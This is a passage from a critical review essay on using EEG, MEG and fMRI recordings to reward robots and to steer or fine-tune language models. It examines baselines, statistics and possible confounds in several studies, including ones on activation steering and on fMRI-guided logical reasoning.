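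Errors are also more serious for these users. A decoder that is right 81% of the time will misjudge about one image in five, and someone with no other way to communicate cannot tell the system that it stopped too early. Requiring a second EEG reading before accepting an image would help if the errors were independent, but it would take longer.

### Rewarding robots and game agents

Researchers used brain signals to train robots and game-playing programs before anyone applied EEG labels to language models. Many used the error-related potential, a characteristic change in the EEG that appears when a person notices a mistake. It seems well suited to this purpose because it is quick and involuntary, and the person only has to watch.

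Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past four obstacles. A decoder estimated p, the probability that a recording contained an error response, and the arm received 1 − p as part of its reward. Kim compared training with this reward to training with two others. The sparse reward gave credit only for completing the task and penalized collisions. The dense reward also depended on how closely the arm followed an ideal path.

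Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the EEG reward, 54% with the dense reward and never with the sparse reward. Kim's description of the EEG result as comparable to the dense one is generous, although results varied widely between runs.

A robot arm that almost never succeeds learns little from a reward given only for success. Almost any signal that arrives at every step and is loosely related to progress could help it, so doing better than training on that reward alone doesn't show that the signal has to come from a brain. A better comparison would use a computer-generated error signal with the same accuracy as the decoder, or occasional button presses from someone watching.

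Kim rewarded a simulated arm using EEG replayed from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot, so nobody watched the simulated arm itself. If a program chose recordings to suit the arm's movements, it would already need information about which movements were mistakes, and could have used that to reward the arm directly. If it played recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward would contain no judgement of the arm's behaviour. Kim doesn't explain how the recordings and movements were matched, so the experiment is weak evidence that human reactions taught the arm anything.

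A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the same dataset and trained the arm for longer. It reports 22% success with the sparse reward and 37% with the best of five weights on the EEG reward. Success fell to 14% with the highest weight, whereas the highest weight tested in Kim's thesis had given the best results. The two studies calculated the reward differently, but the contrast suggests that researchers should choose the weight on separate runs before measuring the benefit. The follow-up compared the EEG reward only with the sparse reward, not the dense one.

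*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* applies EEG to driving. Researchers recorded EEG from 20 people in a realistic driving simulator and used it to guide a program that learns to drive. As with film reviews, the aim was to avoid the slow work of ranking outputs by hand.

Santaniello and colleagues, whose fNIRS decoders performed poorly on new people, did not train an agent on the decoded feedback. For a finer measure of performance, they compared each action with the choices of ten near-optimal programs and averaged the differences. This is a reasonable way to label data for research, but anyone who has ten near-optimal programs can use them to train the agent. Participants reported less mental effort when watching the agent than when controlling it by hand, which supports the hope that passive feedback is easier to give. Some called the watching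 "boring", and the researchers suspect that boredom weakened the signals.

Error-related potentials are harder to use with language models than with robots. A robot's mistake often happens at a definite moment, so researchers know which part of the EEG to examine. A reader may need several sentences to realise that an answer is wrong, and may never notice a convincing falsehood. Because the brain produces this response only when the person detects a mistake, training a model on it would discourage obvious errors but not the ones readers miss.

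## Steering with directions and weights taken from MEG and EEG

Brain recordings can be used to change a model's internal activity as well as to label its outputs. Andric used MEG to make a steering direction, which shifts a model's activations. *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG* (Short, Basart and Erisken, 2026) used EEG to change the attention weight a model gives each word. The main outcomes were how common a model's words were and how well it did on reading comprehension. Neither study had people judge a model's answers.

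### From phase-locking to a steering direction

Andric used SMN4Lang, a public dataset with MEG from 12 people listening to stories in Chinese. The measure of brain activity was phase-locking, which is high when two signals rise and fall with a steady time gap between them:

$$\text{PLV} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} e^{i(\phi_a(t) - \phi_b(t))}\right|$$

Here φ_a(t) and φ_b(t) are the points that the two signals have reached in their cycles at moment t, and N is the number of moments. The value is 1 if the gap between these points never changes and close to 0 if it varies at random. Andric turned these measurements into a steering direction in four steps.

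1. A ridge regression, which limits overfitting by keeping its weights small, learned to predict phase-locking from properties of each word. The properties were the word's frequency, its part of speech, and "embedding change", a measure of how far a GPT model's representation moves when the word arrives. The predicted patterns formed an atlas with an entry for each word.
2. Independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible, reduced the atlas to 20 axes. Each word then had a score on each axis.
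3. An adapter, which is a small regression, learned to predict these scores from the activations of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. TinyLlama's own weights did not change.
4. While TinyLlama wrote, Andric added a multiple of the adapter's weight vector for one axis to the activations at one layer.

The clearest result came from steering a middle layer along an axis related to word frequency. Effects at layer 4 were large but inconsistent, and Andric treats them as secondary. Another axis, number 13, separated function words (such as "of" and "the") from content words. Steering along it had consistent effects in TinyLlama, GPT-2 and Qwen2-0.5B, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

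### How the brain direction compared with text directions

Andric compared the frequency axis with two directions made from text alone. One was an activation-addition vector, the difference between a model's activations on contrasting texts. The other was the weight vector of a text probe, a regression trained to predict word frequency from the activations. The table gives the standardised effect of each direction on the frequency of the words TinyLlama wrote.

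| Direction | Effect on word frequency |
|---|---|
| Activation addition, from text | 1.67 |
| Brain axis | 0.92 |
| Text probe | −0.30 |

A random direction had an effect of −0.02. If that figure also refers to word frequency, it shows that pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction is not enough.

The brain axis clearly beat the text probe, which is the comparison Andric gives in the abstract. But activation addition, which needs no brain recordings, had 1.8 times the effect of the brain axis. The two text methods differed by 1.97, more than the 1.22 gap between the brain axis and the probe, so beating one text direction is weak evidence that the brain axis beats text methods in general.

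Andric also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well and often rises when steering damages the writing. The brain axis gave lower perplexity than the text probe. Its effect on word frequency remained when Andric compared outputs with matched perplexity, which makes general damage to the text a less likely explanation for the effect. The lower perplexity is harder to interpret. Common words are easier to predict, so a direction that makes a model use more of them could lower perplexity without improving the writing.

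The brain and text vectors had a cosine near zero, meaning that they were almost at right angles. This might suggest that the brain data had revealed a new way to control word frequency, but two methods can produce nearly perpendicular vectors from the same text labels. Suppose a model's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, h₁ with a standard deviation of 100 and h₂ with a standard deviation of 1, and that word frequency is:

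$$y = 0.01h_1 + h_2$$

Each coordinate contributes a variance of 1 to y, so both matter equally. A regression returns the weights (0.01, 1). The difference between the average activations for common and rare words is proportional to each coordinate's covariance with y, so it points along (100, 1). Both vectors come from the same labels, without any brain data, yet the cosine between them is 0.02. Two random directions in TinyLlama's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about the same absolute value.

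### What the MEG contributed

The atlas does not contain a separate brain measurement for each word. It contains the responses that the ridge regression predicted from the word's frequency, part of speech and embedding change. If X is a table of these text features, with one row per word, and W holds the weights that the regression learned from the MEG, the atlas is:

$$A = XW$$

An axis combines the columns of A, so a word's score on any axis is a weighted sum of its text features, and the MEG data can affect only the weights. The score is therefore the predicted signal, g(T), that a stricter study would use as a control for real recordings. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, steered models with fMRI responses to the particular problems being solved.

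Even the weights may matter less than they seem to, because ICA is designed to undo mixing. Suppose there are two independent text features, f and n, and the regression predicts 2f + n for one MEG measurement and f − n for another. ICA will recover f and n, as it would if different recordings had given f + 3n and 2f − n. More generally, if ICA keeps as many axes as there are distinct text features, the axes do not depend on the weights, provided that the weights don't merge or erase any feature. If it keeps fewer, the weights determine which combinations of features are kept, and the MEG influences only that choice.

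Andric rebuilt the atlas to test how much the axes depend on particular features. Without the GPT embedding-change features, or with embeddings from word2vec, an older and simpler model, the matched axes correlated with the originals at between 0.64 and 0.95 in absolute value. This is good evidence that the axes are not just a copy of what GPT represents. But when Andric removed word frequency, the frequency axis's correlation with the original fell to 0.19, or about 4% shared variance, so Andric calls that axis supervised.

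The frequency result is therefore close to circular. Andric put word frequency into the atlas, found an axis that tracks it, located that axis in TinyLlama's activations, and used it to change word frequency. The same concern applies to axis 13, because function and content words are different parts of speech, and part of speech was also an input. Andric reasonably treats frequency and part of speech only as sanity checks on what the axes mean, and validates the axes against independent word lists. But the strongest steering results concern these two properties.

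Rerunning the pipeline with circularly shifted MEG recordings would show how much the real recordings contributed. Researchers would keep the stories, the text features and every later step unchanged, and repeat the process for perhaps 100 different shifts. For each shift, they would have to choose the most promising of the 20 axes, the layer and the strength by the same rule as for the real data. If the shifted recordings often gave an effect near 0.92, the text features and the search would explain the direction's success. If they rarely did, the real relationship between words and phase-locking must have helped.

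Success on that test would not show that MEG adds something text cannot. The weights describe how 12 people's brains respond to properties of words, and the resulting direction is the same for every user. The direction might be a useful way to organise a model's activations, and Andric's claim is closer to that than to measuring what anyone wants.

### When the text baseline is badly made

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, show how much a text direction's success depends on where its activations come from. They steered three models with between seven and nine billion parameters towards 20 targets. Eleven were subjects to mention, such as cats or coffee, seven were styles, such as using many emojis, and the other two were refusing to answer and answering with nonsense. They varied only the text and the position from which they read the activations used to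 build each steering vector, and they added every vector to the model's activations in the same way.

To make a model use emojis, for example, researchers can give it a question with an instruction to use them, then read its activations before it answers. They can also give it an answer full of emojis and average the activations over that answer. Researchers used a judging model to check whether each output showed the intended behaviour and was still readable. The table gives the average success rates.

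| Text used to build the vector | Activations at the final token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best choice of activations steered the model successfully more than twice as often as the worst, even though the worst came from text that contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, while activations taken afterwards mostly reflect what it has already done. They tested this on tasks such as giving a word's opposite, where the model has little left to compute once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations from text that included it.

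They also removed the component of the weaker vectors along a direction built from the moment before the behaviour. Success fell by 3 to 7 percentage points for vectors made from answers alone and by 8 to 22 points for vectors made from the instruction, question and answer together. This supports their account, since success fell more for the stronger of the two kinds.

Ye and colleagues improved the vectors further with a small change in how they built them. They took the activations for a prompt that made the behaviour likely and subtracted the activations for the same final question and opening words without the instruction or examples. For vectors built by averaging, this raised mean success across the three models from 29% with no subtraction to 71%. Subtracting ordinary contrasting examples instead gave 51%.

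These figures use the best layer and strength for each vector, so they probably overstate what a developer would get with settings chosen in advance. The main ranking held when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The percentages don't transfer to Andric's experiment, because none of the researchers' targets was word frequency and their models were much larger than TinyLlama. Even so, a brain direction that beats a text direction by less than the difference between a good and a bad source may only have beaten a bad baseline.

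The brain direction may also be weaker than it could be, because Andric's adapter learns from activations for words the model has already received, which Ye and colleagues' results suggest are often a poor source. Training the adapter on the activations just before each word might give a better direction. A fair comparison would select the source, layer and strength for the brain and text methods from the same options, using prompts separate from the test prompts.

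Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how researchers extract the features. According to *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), steering through activations often does worse than a plain instruction. A study of word frequency should therefore also test a prompt that asks the model to use common words, which is easy to write.

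### EEG as attention weights

Short and colleagues left the activations alone and changed attention, using a method adapted from the one in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. That method gets a model to follow an instruction by increasing the attention it pays to the instruction's words. If a model gives word j the attention a_j, multiplying each word's attention by a weight m_j and rescaling the results to add up to one gives:

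$$a'_j = \frac{m_j a_j}{\sum_k m_k a_k}$$

Suppose the attention on four words is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Doubling the weight of the third word changes these to about 0.33, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.08. The model now draws as much on the third word as on the first, without any training.

Short and colleagues took the weights from EEG in ZuCo, the reading dataset that Harada and Oseki also used. Theta (slow) and gamma (fast) activity raised a word's weight, and alpha activity, which lies between them in frequency, lowered it. The researchers applied the weights to early layers of Llama-3.2-3B and tested the model on reading comprehension, where accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The gains were clearest with EEG averaged over many readers who had been given a specific task.

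The gains also amount to few answers. The task-specific part of ZuCo's first release has 407 sentences. If each sentence had one question, a gain of 0.4 points would mean fewer than two extra correct answers, and 1.4 points would mean about six. A net gain of six could come from the weights improving 13 answers and worsening seven, for which a sign test would give p = 0.26. A similar gain in several settings is more convincing than a gain in one, but settings that share the same questions and recordings are not independent tests.

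Short and colleagues report that control experiments with shuffled and misaligned EEG confirm that the gains depend on aligning the EEG with the words in time. These controls make it unlikely that just any uneven set of weights would help, but they can't rule out word length or eye movements as the source of the gains. Long, rare and surprising words often carry the content of a sentence, so weights based on length or rarity might help a model in the same way.

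Their abstract mentions no comparison with weights from gaze, word length or surprisal (how unexpected a word is in its context). Gaze is the most important of these because ZuCo's EEG features already depend on where a reader looks. Each theta wave lasts about an eighth to a quarter of a second, and a glance at a word often lasts no longer, so even the measured strength of theta may partly reflect how long the reader looked. For text that nobody has read in a laboratory, researchers could use E-Z Reader, a model of reading that predicts how long people will look at each word. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) compares E-Z Reader's output with human gaze and with the attention of language models.

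The benefit from task-specific reading may have a fairly simple explanation. In that part of ZuCo, people searched each sentence for a particular relation, such as someone winning an award, and reported whether it was there. Their EEG could show which words held the answer, and the weights would then give the model the result of the readers' search. That would be a real use of brain data, but a stronger model could find the same words by itself.

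### An earlier test with gaze and word frequency

*Human brain activity for machine attention* (Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett, 2020), an older study on ZuCo, did compare EEG with signals that are easier to obtain. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to detect relations or names in sentences, and in some versions also trained the network's attention to follow EEG, gaze or word frequency. The networks received none of these signals during testing. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row averages the 14 EEG settings that the researchers report.

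| Guide for attention | Relations, SemEval | Relations, Wikipedia | Names, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.56 | 54.67 | 74.72 |
| Word frequency | 66.52 | 60.64 | 77.61 |
| Gaze | 68.62 | 58.75 | 77.33 |
| EEG, best of 14 settings | 71.34 | 60.74 | 77.63 |
| EEG, average of 14 settings | 70.20 | 55.05 | 77.33 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that EEG is more informative than strong baselines. The best EEG setting leads on all three datasets, but on two of them it beats word frequency by 0.1 points or less, and a different setting is best each time. On average, the EEG settings do worse than no guide on SemEval and much worse than word frequency on Wikipedia.

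The gaze and word-frequency data covered more than ten times as many sentences as the EEG data, so more recordings might have widened EEG's lead. On SemEval, where word frequency and gaze both made the network worse, EEG did less harm. But on Wikipedia, a list of word counts gave almost all of the six-point gain. Without that baseline, the gain would have looked like strong evidence for brain data.

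### Directions for one reader

Averaged recordings can't personalise a model, so some researchers look for directions specific to one person. Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, used ZuCo data from 30 readers. For each reader, they trained a probe to predict EEG strength at each word from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and compared it with a single probe trained on all readers. They kept all words from a sentence together in either the training or the test data. For fast gamma activity, the personal probes' predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.183, and the shared probe's at 0.020.

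The researchers' controls are better than most. Shuffling the EEG between words reduced the correlation to 0.001. After they removed the effects of word length, frequency, position and surprisal, the personal probes still reached 0.169, compared with 0.057 for the shared one. Personal probes had no significant advantage in predicting how many times a reader looked at a word, which suggests that a separate probe doesn't automatically perform better by fitting one person's noise.

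This is decent evidence that the relationship between EEG and text differs from reader to reader. It is weaker evidence that the readers' thoughts differ, because fast gamma at the scalp overlaps with electrical activity from muscles, and people may tense their faces differently as they read.

Subramanian and colleagues say that the personal directions are stable over time and don't transfer between people. Both results come from probes that predict pupil size, measured with an eye tracker, and not brain signals. Probes trained on the two halves of a session had a cosine similarity of 0.824, and a probe's correlation fell from 0.369 on its own reader to 0.143 on others. The same kind of probe reached only 0.261 on held-out sentences, so the 0.369 may include sentences from the probe's training data.

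Subramanian and colleagues present the directions as a foundation for personalising models with EEG, but they only read from the model and did not steer it. Adding a reader's gamma direction would push the model towards text that the direction links to stronger gamma in that reader. The reader might not prefer that text, so a study would need to ask them. A useful test would compare the reader's own direction with another reader's and with one built from the reader's past ratings, on texts that were not used to build any of the three.

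## fMRI-guided steering and fine-tuning for logical reasoning

Xiao and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether brain recordings can improve a language model beyond ordinary training on text labels. They used fMRI from people solving logic problems to steer and fine-tune language models, then compared the fine-tuned models with models trained only on the correct answers.

The experiment measured accuracy on logic problems, not behavioural alignment. The correct answer Z to a logic problem follows from its text T, so H(Z | T) is zero and a brain recording can't add information about Z. But models still make mistakes on these problems, and a recording might help them use the text better.

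Prado, Mutreja and Booth (2012) had already used part of the fMRI dataset in *Fractionating the Neural Substrates of Transitive Reasoning*, a study of how people work out an order from comparisons. In each trial, three premises appeared two seconds apart, and then a conclusion appeared. The participant had six seconds to press one of two buttons to say whether it followed from the premises. Most of the language models had to reply "True" or "False" without first writing out any reasoning.

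### From a recording to a change in the activations

For each person and each layer of a model, the researchers fitted a regression, W, that predicts the person's voxel responses from the model's activations. They fitted it separately for syllogisms and transitive problems. They then took a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right, and aimed to change the model's activations for that problem, x, so that the predicted response, Wx, became more like the person's recorded response, v.

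The gradient is the direction in which a small change to x increases the similarity fastest. If similarity is minus half the squared error, the gradient is:

$$\nabla_x S = W^{\top}(v - Wx)$$

The term in brackets is the error in the predicted response, and Wᵀ converts it into a change in the activations. Suppose there is one voxel and two activations, with W = (2, 1) and x = (1, 1). The predicted response is 3. If the recorded response is 5, the error is 2 and the gradient is (4, 2). Adding a tenth of the gradient changes x to (1.4, 1.2) and the predicted response to 4, which halves the error. Xiao and colleagues mostly used cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two patterns and ignores their overall size. Cosine similarity gives a similar gradient.

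They repeated this for up to 200 steps, changing several middle layers together. They capped the total change at each layer at ασ, where σ is the typical distance between a problem's activations and the average over all problems. An α of 1 limits the change to that distance, while an α of 10 lets the activations move ten times as far, well outside their normal range.

The regression has thousands of inputs but only about 35 problems to learn from, and its form limits what the recordings can contribute. Any voxel pattern u that passes through Wᵀ becomes a mixture of the model's own activations:

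$$W^{\top}u = \sum_i c_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

Here x_i is the model's activations for problem i and x̄ is their average. The fMRI recordings affect only the coefficients c_i, which set how far to move towards or away from the model's representation of each problem. Random numbers used in place of the recordings also produce a mixture of the model's activations, which helps explain why they had some effect too.

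### What it means to correct 100% of wrong answers

Across six models, the method corrected every wrong answer it was tried on. The search checked the model's answer every five steps, up to 40 times with each person's recordings, and stopped as soon as the answer was correct. A problem counted as corrected if any one person's recordings worked, so a problem that all ten people had solved could get up to 400 checks. Each problem also had only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer to the other one always corrected it.

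The researchers therefore needed the answer key to choose which problems to change and when to stop. Their results show that a successful change exists and that an fMRI-guided search can find it, but not that the method could correct a model's answer to a question nobody has solved.

Success rates for individual people ranged from 52% to 86%. If each person's recordings had an independent 60% chance of correcting a problem, at least one of eight people's recordings would correct it 99.9% of the time. These chances are probably not independent, because some answers are harder to change than others, but pooling people still makes a rate near 100% much less surprising.

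In a more informative comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave the search random numbers in place of the fMRI data and, separately, tried as many random directions as there were brain-derived ones. Both baselines also used the answer key. When the limit on the change was small, the search corrected many more answers with the fMRI data than with either baseline, so the recordings seem to have helped it find smaller changes that produced the correct answer. Recordings from regions involved in deduction also worked better than those from language or multiple-demand regions.

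People who were more accurate at the task tended to provide more useful recordings, with a correlation of 0.61 across the ten people (p = 0.059). This would make sense if better reasoning left a more useful signal in the brain. But two of the six models, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, accounted for most of the correlation, which was 0.09 for the other four combined.

On problems that the models had already answered correctly, the method made 1.6% of the answers wrong with α at 1, 13.0% at 2, 28.9% at 4 and 37.6% at 10. These are averages over people, so they are better compared with the individual success rates of 52% to 86% than with the pooled 100%.

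Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly, and a method using one person's recordings would correct 70% of its errors and spoil 37.6% of its right answers. Applying the method to every problem would lower accuracy to 0.8 × 0.624 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 64%. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the search on right answers ran for at most 50 steps. Still, even a method that corrected every error could make a model less accurate if developers didn't know which answers were wrong and applied it to all of them.

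Xiao and colleagues argue for concentrating on the model's wrong answers by picturing a boundary between activations that lead to the right answer and those that lead to the wrong one. If the person and the model are both on the correct side, moving the model towards the person could make its answer more or less secure, depending on which of them is further from the boundary. If only the person is on the correct side, the same move should help, provided that the model and the brain represent the problem in similar ways.

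That is a reasonable way to look for shared structure, but a large push in any direction can change an answer, so results from wrong answers alone can't show whether the push moved the model towards the truth or just disrupted it. Researchers could compare how often fMRI signals and random signals of the same strength change right answers. If the fMRI signals corrected more errors than the random ones without spoiling more right answers, that would be good evidence that they pointed towards the truth.

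### One direction for new problems

A developer can't record ten people solving every question a user might ask. Xiao and colleagues therefore averaged the successful changes at each layer to get a fixed steering direction for each type of problem, then added a multiple of that direction to the activations on new problems. This takes almost no compute and needs no new recordings or answer key.

Accuracy on new problems typically rose at moderate steering strengths and fell at higher ones, while random directions had little or no effect. The researchers say that steering worked better in some models than in others and that the best strength differed by model. For example, they searched strengths from 0.02 to 0.2 for Llama3-8B and from 0.1 to 1.0 for Llama2-7B. They also adapted the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. For this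 model, they added the direction as it generated each token of reasoning.

Random directions are too weak a baseline for this step, because the averaged direction came only from changes that had produced correct answers. Even if the search had tried random changes and kept the ones that worked, averaging them would tend to cancel the parts unrelated to the answer and leave a direction that favours correct answers. The researchers had already found some successful changes using random signals, and averaging those would have given a much fairer comparison.

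The averaged direction might also raise accuracy by correcting a bias toward answering "True" rather than by improving reasoning. In the fMRI dataset, the conclusion followed from the premises in two-thirds of the problems, but the new test problems were balanced. A model that gets 90% of true conclusions right and 50% of false ones scores 70% on a balanced test. If its evidence for and against a conclusion is normally distributed, making it more willing to say "False" could raise its accuracy to 73.9% without improving its ability to tell true conclusions from false ones. Separate results for true and false conclusions would help show whether this happened, but the researchers' breakdown by problem type combines them.

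### Adding fMRI to training on labels

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, which offers a better test of gains beyond text labels. In one version, they trained six models to reproduce the successful changes without adding them at run time, while keeping their activations steady on problems they had already answered correctly. In another, which they tested on ten models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, they combined the brain signal with ordinary training on the correct answers. The combined loss was:

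$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \lambda \sum_{q}\frac{1}{|S_q|}\sum_{s \in S_q}\sum_{l}\text{Sim}\left(W_{s,l}\,x_{q,l},\; v_{s,q}\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss for giving the wrong label. The second, weighted by λ, rewards activations that predict the recorded brain responses. It covers each problem q that the model originally got wrong, each layer l, and each person s in S_q, the group who got that problem right. The researchers computed W before training and used no results from the earlier search for corrections. Models trained only on labels had λ set to zero, and both groups of models learned from the same 70 problems.

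Adding fMRI data raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points over labels alone, and individual models gained 0.5 to 6.4 points. Each model had five training runs. The test problems used new names and adjectives, and the researchers presented the premises in every possible order. The three-premise test set had 1,600 problems in six orders each, so a 2.2-point gain there would mean about 211 more correct answers out of 9,600, equivalent to about 35 problems answered correctly in all six orders.

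The researchers compared the two kinds of training with paired t-tests over the five runs and reported significant gains. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from a lucky random seed. But every run used recordings of the same ten people solving the same 70 problems, so the tests don't measure how much the gain would vary with other people's brains or a different training set.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to propositional reasoning, a type of problem absent from the training data. An example is deciding whether P is false, given that if P then Q, and that Q is false. The best of five runs of Mistral-7B with fMRI and labels scored 83.7%, versus 70.5% for the best of five runs with labels alone. This difference of 13.2 points, about 79 of the 600 test problems, is the basis for the gain of "up to 13%" in the abstract.

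A gain of that size on a new type of reasoning is impressive, but it is the largest of many results. Comparing best runs also favours the method whose results vary more, because the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods had the same average accuracy but standard deviations of 8 and 3 points, their best runs would typically differ by almost 6 points. The average over all five runs would be a better headline figure. The researchers also report gains on 315 questions from FOLIO, a set of logic questions in more natural language.

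The gains don't seem to extend to general ability. The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, school mathematics and two sets of programming tasks. Averaged over the ten models, adding fMRI to the labels changed these scores by between −0.4 and +0.1 points. One exception was Llama2-7B, which scored 41.1% on the general-knowledge test after training on labels alone and 37.4% with fMRI added. It scored 36.8% before training, so adding fMRI prevented most of the improvement that labels alone produced.

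### What the control signals ruled out

The table describes what happened when the researchers replaced the fMRI from deductive regions with something else.

| Replacement | Used to correct wrong answers | Used in training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random signals | Fewer corrections when changes were small | Some gain over labels alone, but less than with fMRI |
| Random directions | Fewer corrections when changes were small | Not reported |
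| The correct answer, written as a code | Not reported | No improvement on random signals, and sometimes worse than labels alone |
| fMRI from multiple-demand or language regions | Fewer corrections | Not reported |

The first row shows that the 2.2-point gain overstates what the brain recordings contributed, because random signals also beat labels alone. Xiao and colleagues say the random signals worked by drawing on information already in the model's activations. The fMRI's contribution is therefore its advantage over random signals. The researchers show this advantage in a chart and call it significant.

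Beating random signals is still an achievement, because a system that appears to use fMRI may not depend on it. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026) connected fMRI to a version of Llama 3.2 and tested whether the system could pick the right text from 100 options. It succeeded 42.86% of the time, but scored almost the same with every fMRI value set to zero, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the language model.

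A further test added between 32 and 192 computer-generated problems, with labels but no fMRI, to Mistral-7B's training data. The fMRI data still helped at every amount. This is evidence against regularisation as the explanation, since regularisation should matter less as training data grows. It also counts somewhat against the idea that fMRI only offset the excess of true conclusions, because the added problems were balanced, and adding 192 of them lowered the share of true conclusions from about two-thirds to about 55%.

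However, the test covered one model, apparently with one random seed. A program can generate and label as many of these logic problems as a developer wants, at almost no cost. To justify collecting fMRI data for logic, researchers would have to show that the data still help after adding more generated problems stops helping.

The study lacks three useful control signals. The first is real fMRI recordings shuffled among the problems within each scanning run, which would preserve the patterns across voxels but break the link between each recording and its problem. Shuffling only among problems with the same answer would test whether the recordings contain anything useful beyond that answer.

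Another language model's activations would also be a strong control. A larger model that solves the problems could supply a target in place of v for every problem, including any number of new ones, without scanner noise. This comparison is particularly important because, in work on speech models, tuning towards a text model's activations achieved most or all of the benefit of tuning towards fMRI.

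The third missing control is each person's response time. The researchers estimated brain responses using one average response time for each type of problem, so a problem that took someone longer than average would tend to produce a larger estimated response. The fMRI data could therefore partly reflect how hard each problem was, which response times can measure more cheaply.

The study also lacks two simpler comparisons. The first is letting the same models write out their reasoning, which might correct many of the mistakes without any training. The second is using a steering vector derived without brain data. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, in a 2025 conference paper, derived such vectors for reasoning from a model's own activations. Comparing one with the averaged brain direction would show whether fMRI gives a better direction than text does.

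### Could the recordings contain the button press?

The fMRI recordings might help a model because they contain the person's answer. This is an inference from the study's design, and the researchers report no direct test of it. They used a recording as a target only when the person answered correctly, so the button pressed in those trials always matched the correct answer. If one button always meant "valid", brain activity that reflected the button press would also reveal the correct answer.

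Some of the chosen voxels could contain activity related to movement. Xiao and colleagues' deductive regions included the precentral gyrus on both sides of the brain, which contains the main area controlling movement. They took the regions from a 2011 meta-analysis that, according to *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, placed the precentral gyrus in a core network for deduction. It may belong there because it helps with reasoning, or because deduction studies usually require a response. The studies listed in *Neural Correlates of Causal Inferences in Discourse Understanding and Logical Problem-Solving* include many in which people answered by pressing buttons. Xiao and colleagues also selected voxels by their response between the conclusion and the button press, which favoured activity just before the press.

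The signal would probably be fairly weak. *A neuroimaging dataset of deductive reasoning in school-aged children* (Lytle, Prado and Booth, 2020) describes a companion study in which children did the same tasks using a right-handed button box. If the adults used one too, their answers differed only in which finger of that hand they moved. Distinguishing fingers with fMRI is possible but harder than distinguishing hands, and the researchers smoothed their images. The precentral voxels may also lie outside the part that controls the hand.

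Activity in a region that doesn't control movement can still reveal the answer, because the person must decide whether the conclusion follows before pressing anything. Preprocessing may have strengthened this signal slightly. The software that estimated the brain responses chose its settings using groups of similar trials, which the researchers defined partly by whether the conclusion was true. It would therefore have favoured settings that made responses to problems with the same answer more alike.

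fMRI is unlikely to have helped only by giving the middle layers the correct answer. The best evidence against this explanation is the control that used the correct answer in place of fMRI. If the explanation were right, the control should have helped at least as much as fMRI, but it did no better than random signals.

A control that replaces the fMRI data with one value for "True" and another for "False" doesn't fully rule out that the fMRI data help by leaking the answer, because this code is a very different training target from hundreds of noisy voxels in each of ten people. The voxels may provide the answer in a form that varies with the person's confidence, or the variety of targets may make training more stable. A closer control would be artificial fMRI data with realistic noise and the same number of voxels, in which only the answer differs between problems. Removing the precentral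 voxels would be an even easier check.

*Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* reports independent fMRI evidence that part of the parietal cortex represents how the items in a transitive problem relate to each other. The deductive regions included parietal cortex, so the recordings probably contained some information about the reasoning itself, not just the response. It is still unclear whether that information produced the gains.

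### Settings that differed between models

Six of the ten models in the main comparison used at least one non-default setting. Xiao and colleagues measured similarity by squared error for Qwen2-7B and Llama2-7B because it gave slightly better results, and used a lower λ for Qwen2-1.5B. For Qwen3-4B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.3-70B, they left out three people whose recordings had corrected fewer than 60% of wrong answers. They had already dropped seven others from the dataset.

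The researchers also began Llama2-7B's combined training from a version they had already fine-tuned with the brain data, because this gave better results. The model therefore had more training than its label-only counterpart, which makes its gain hard to attribute to fMRI.

The researchers used validation problems to decide which stage of training to keep, but they don't say whether they also used them to choose these settings. If they chose by test accuracy, the reported gains are too high. If two settings were equally good and each measured accuracy had a standard error of one point, picking the better result would add an average of 0.56 points by chance, which is more than the smallest gain in the study. The label-only models could not benefit in this way because they had no similarity measure, people or λ to choose.

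The settings are unlikely to explain all of the gains, since Mistral-7B used the defaults and had the largest reported gain on propositional problems. Accuracy also tended to rise as the researchers added more people's recordings, and including people who were worse at the task did no harm. This supports the claim that the method doesn't depend on one person's unusual brain activity.

### A second dataset

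Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a relational-reasoning task from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. People saw two pairs of pictures. The top pair differed in either shape or texture, and people had to say whether the bottom pair differed in the same way. The language models received written descriptions of the pictures. The researchers randomly chose 20 people from more than 1,000 and tested five models.

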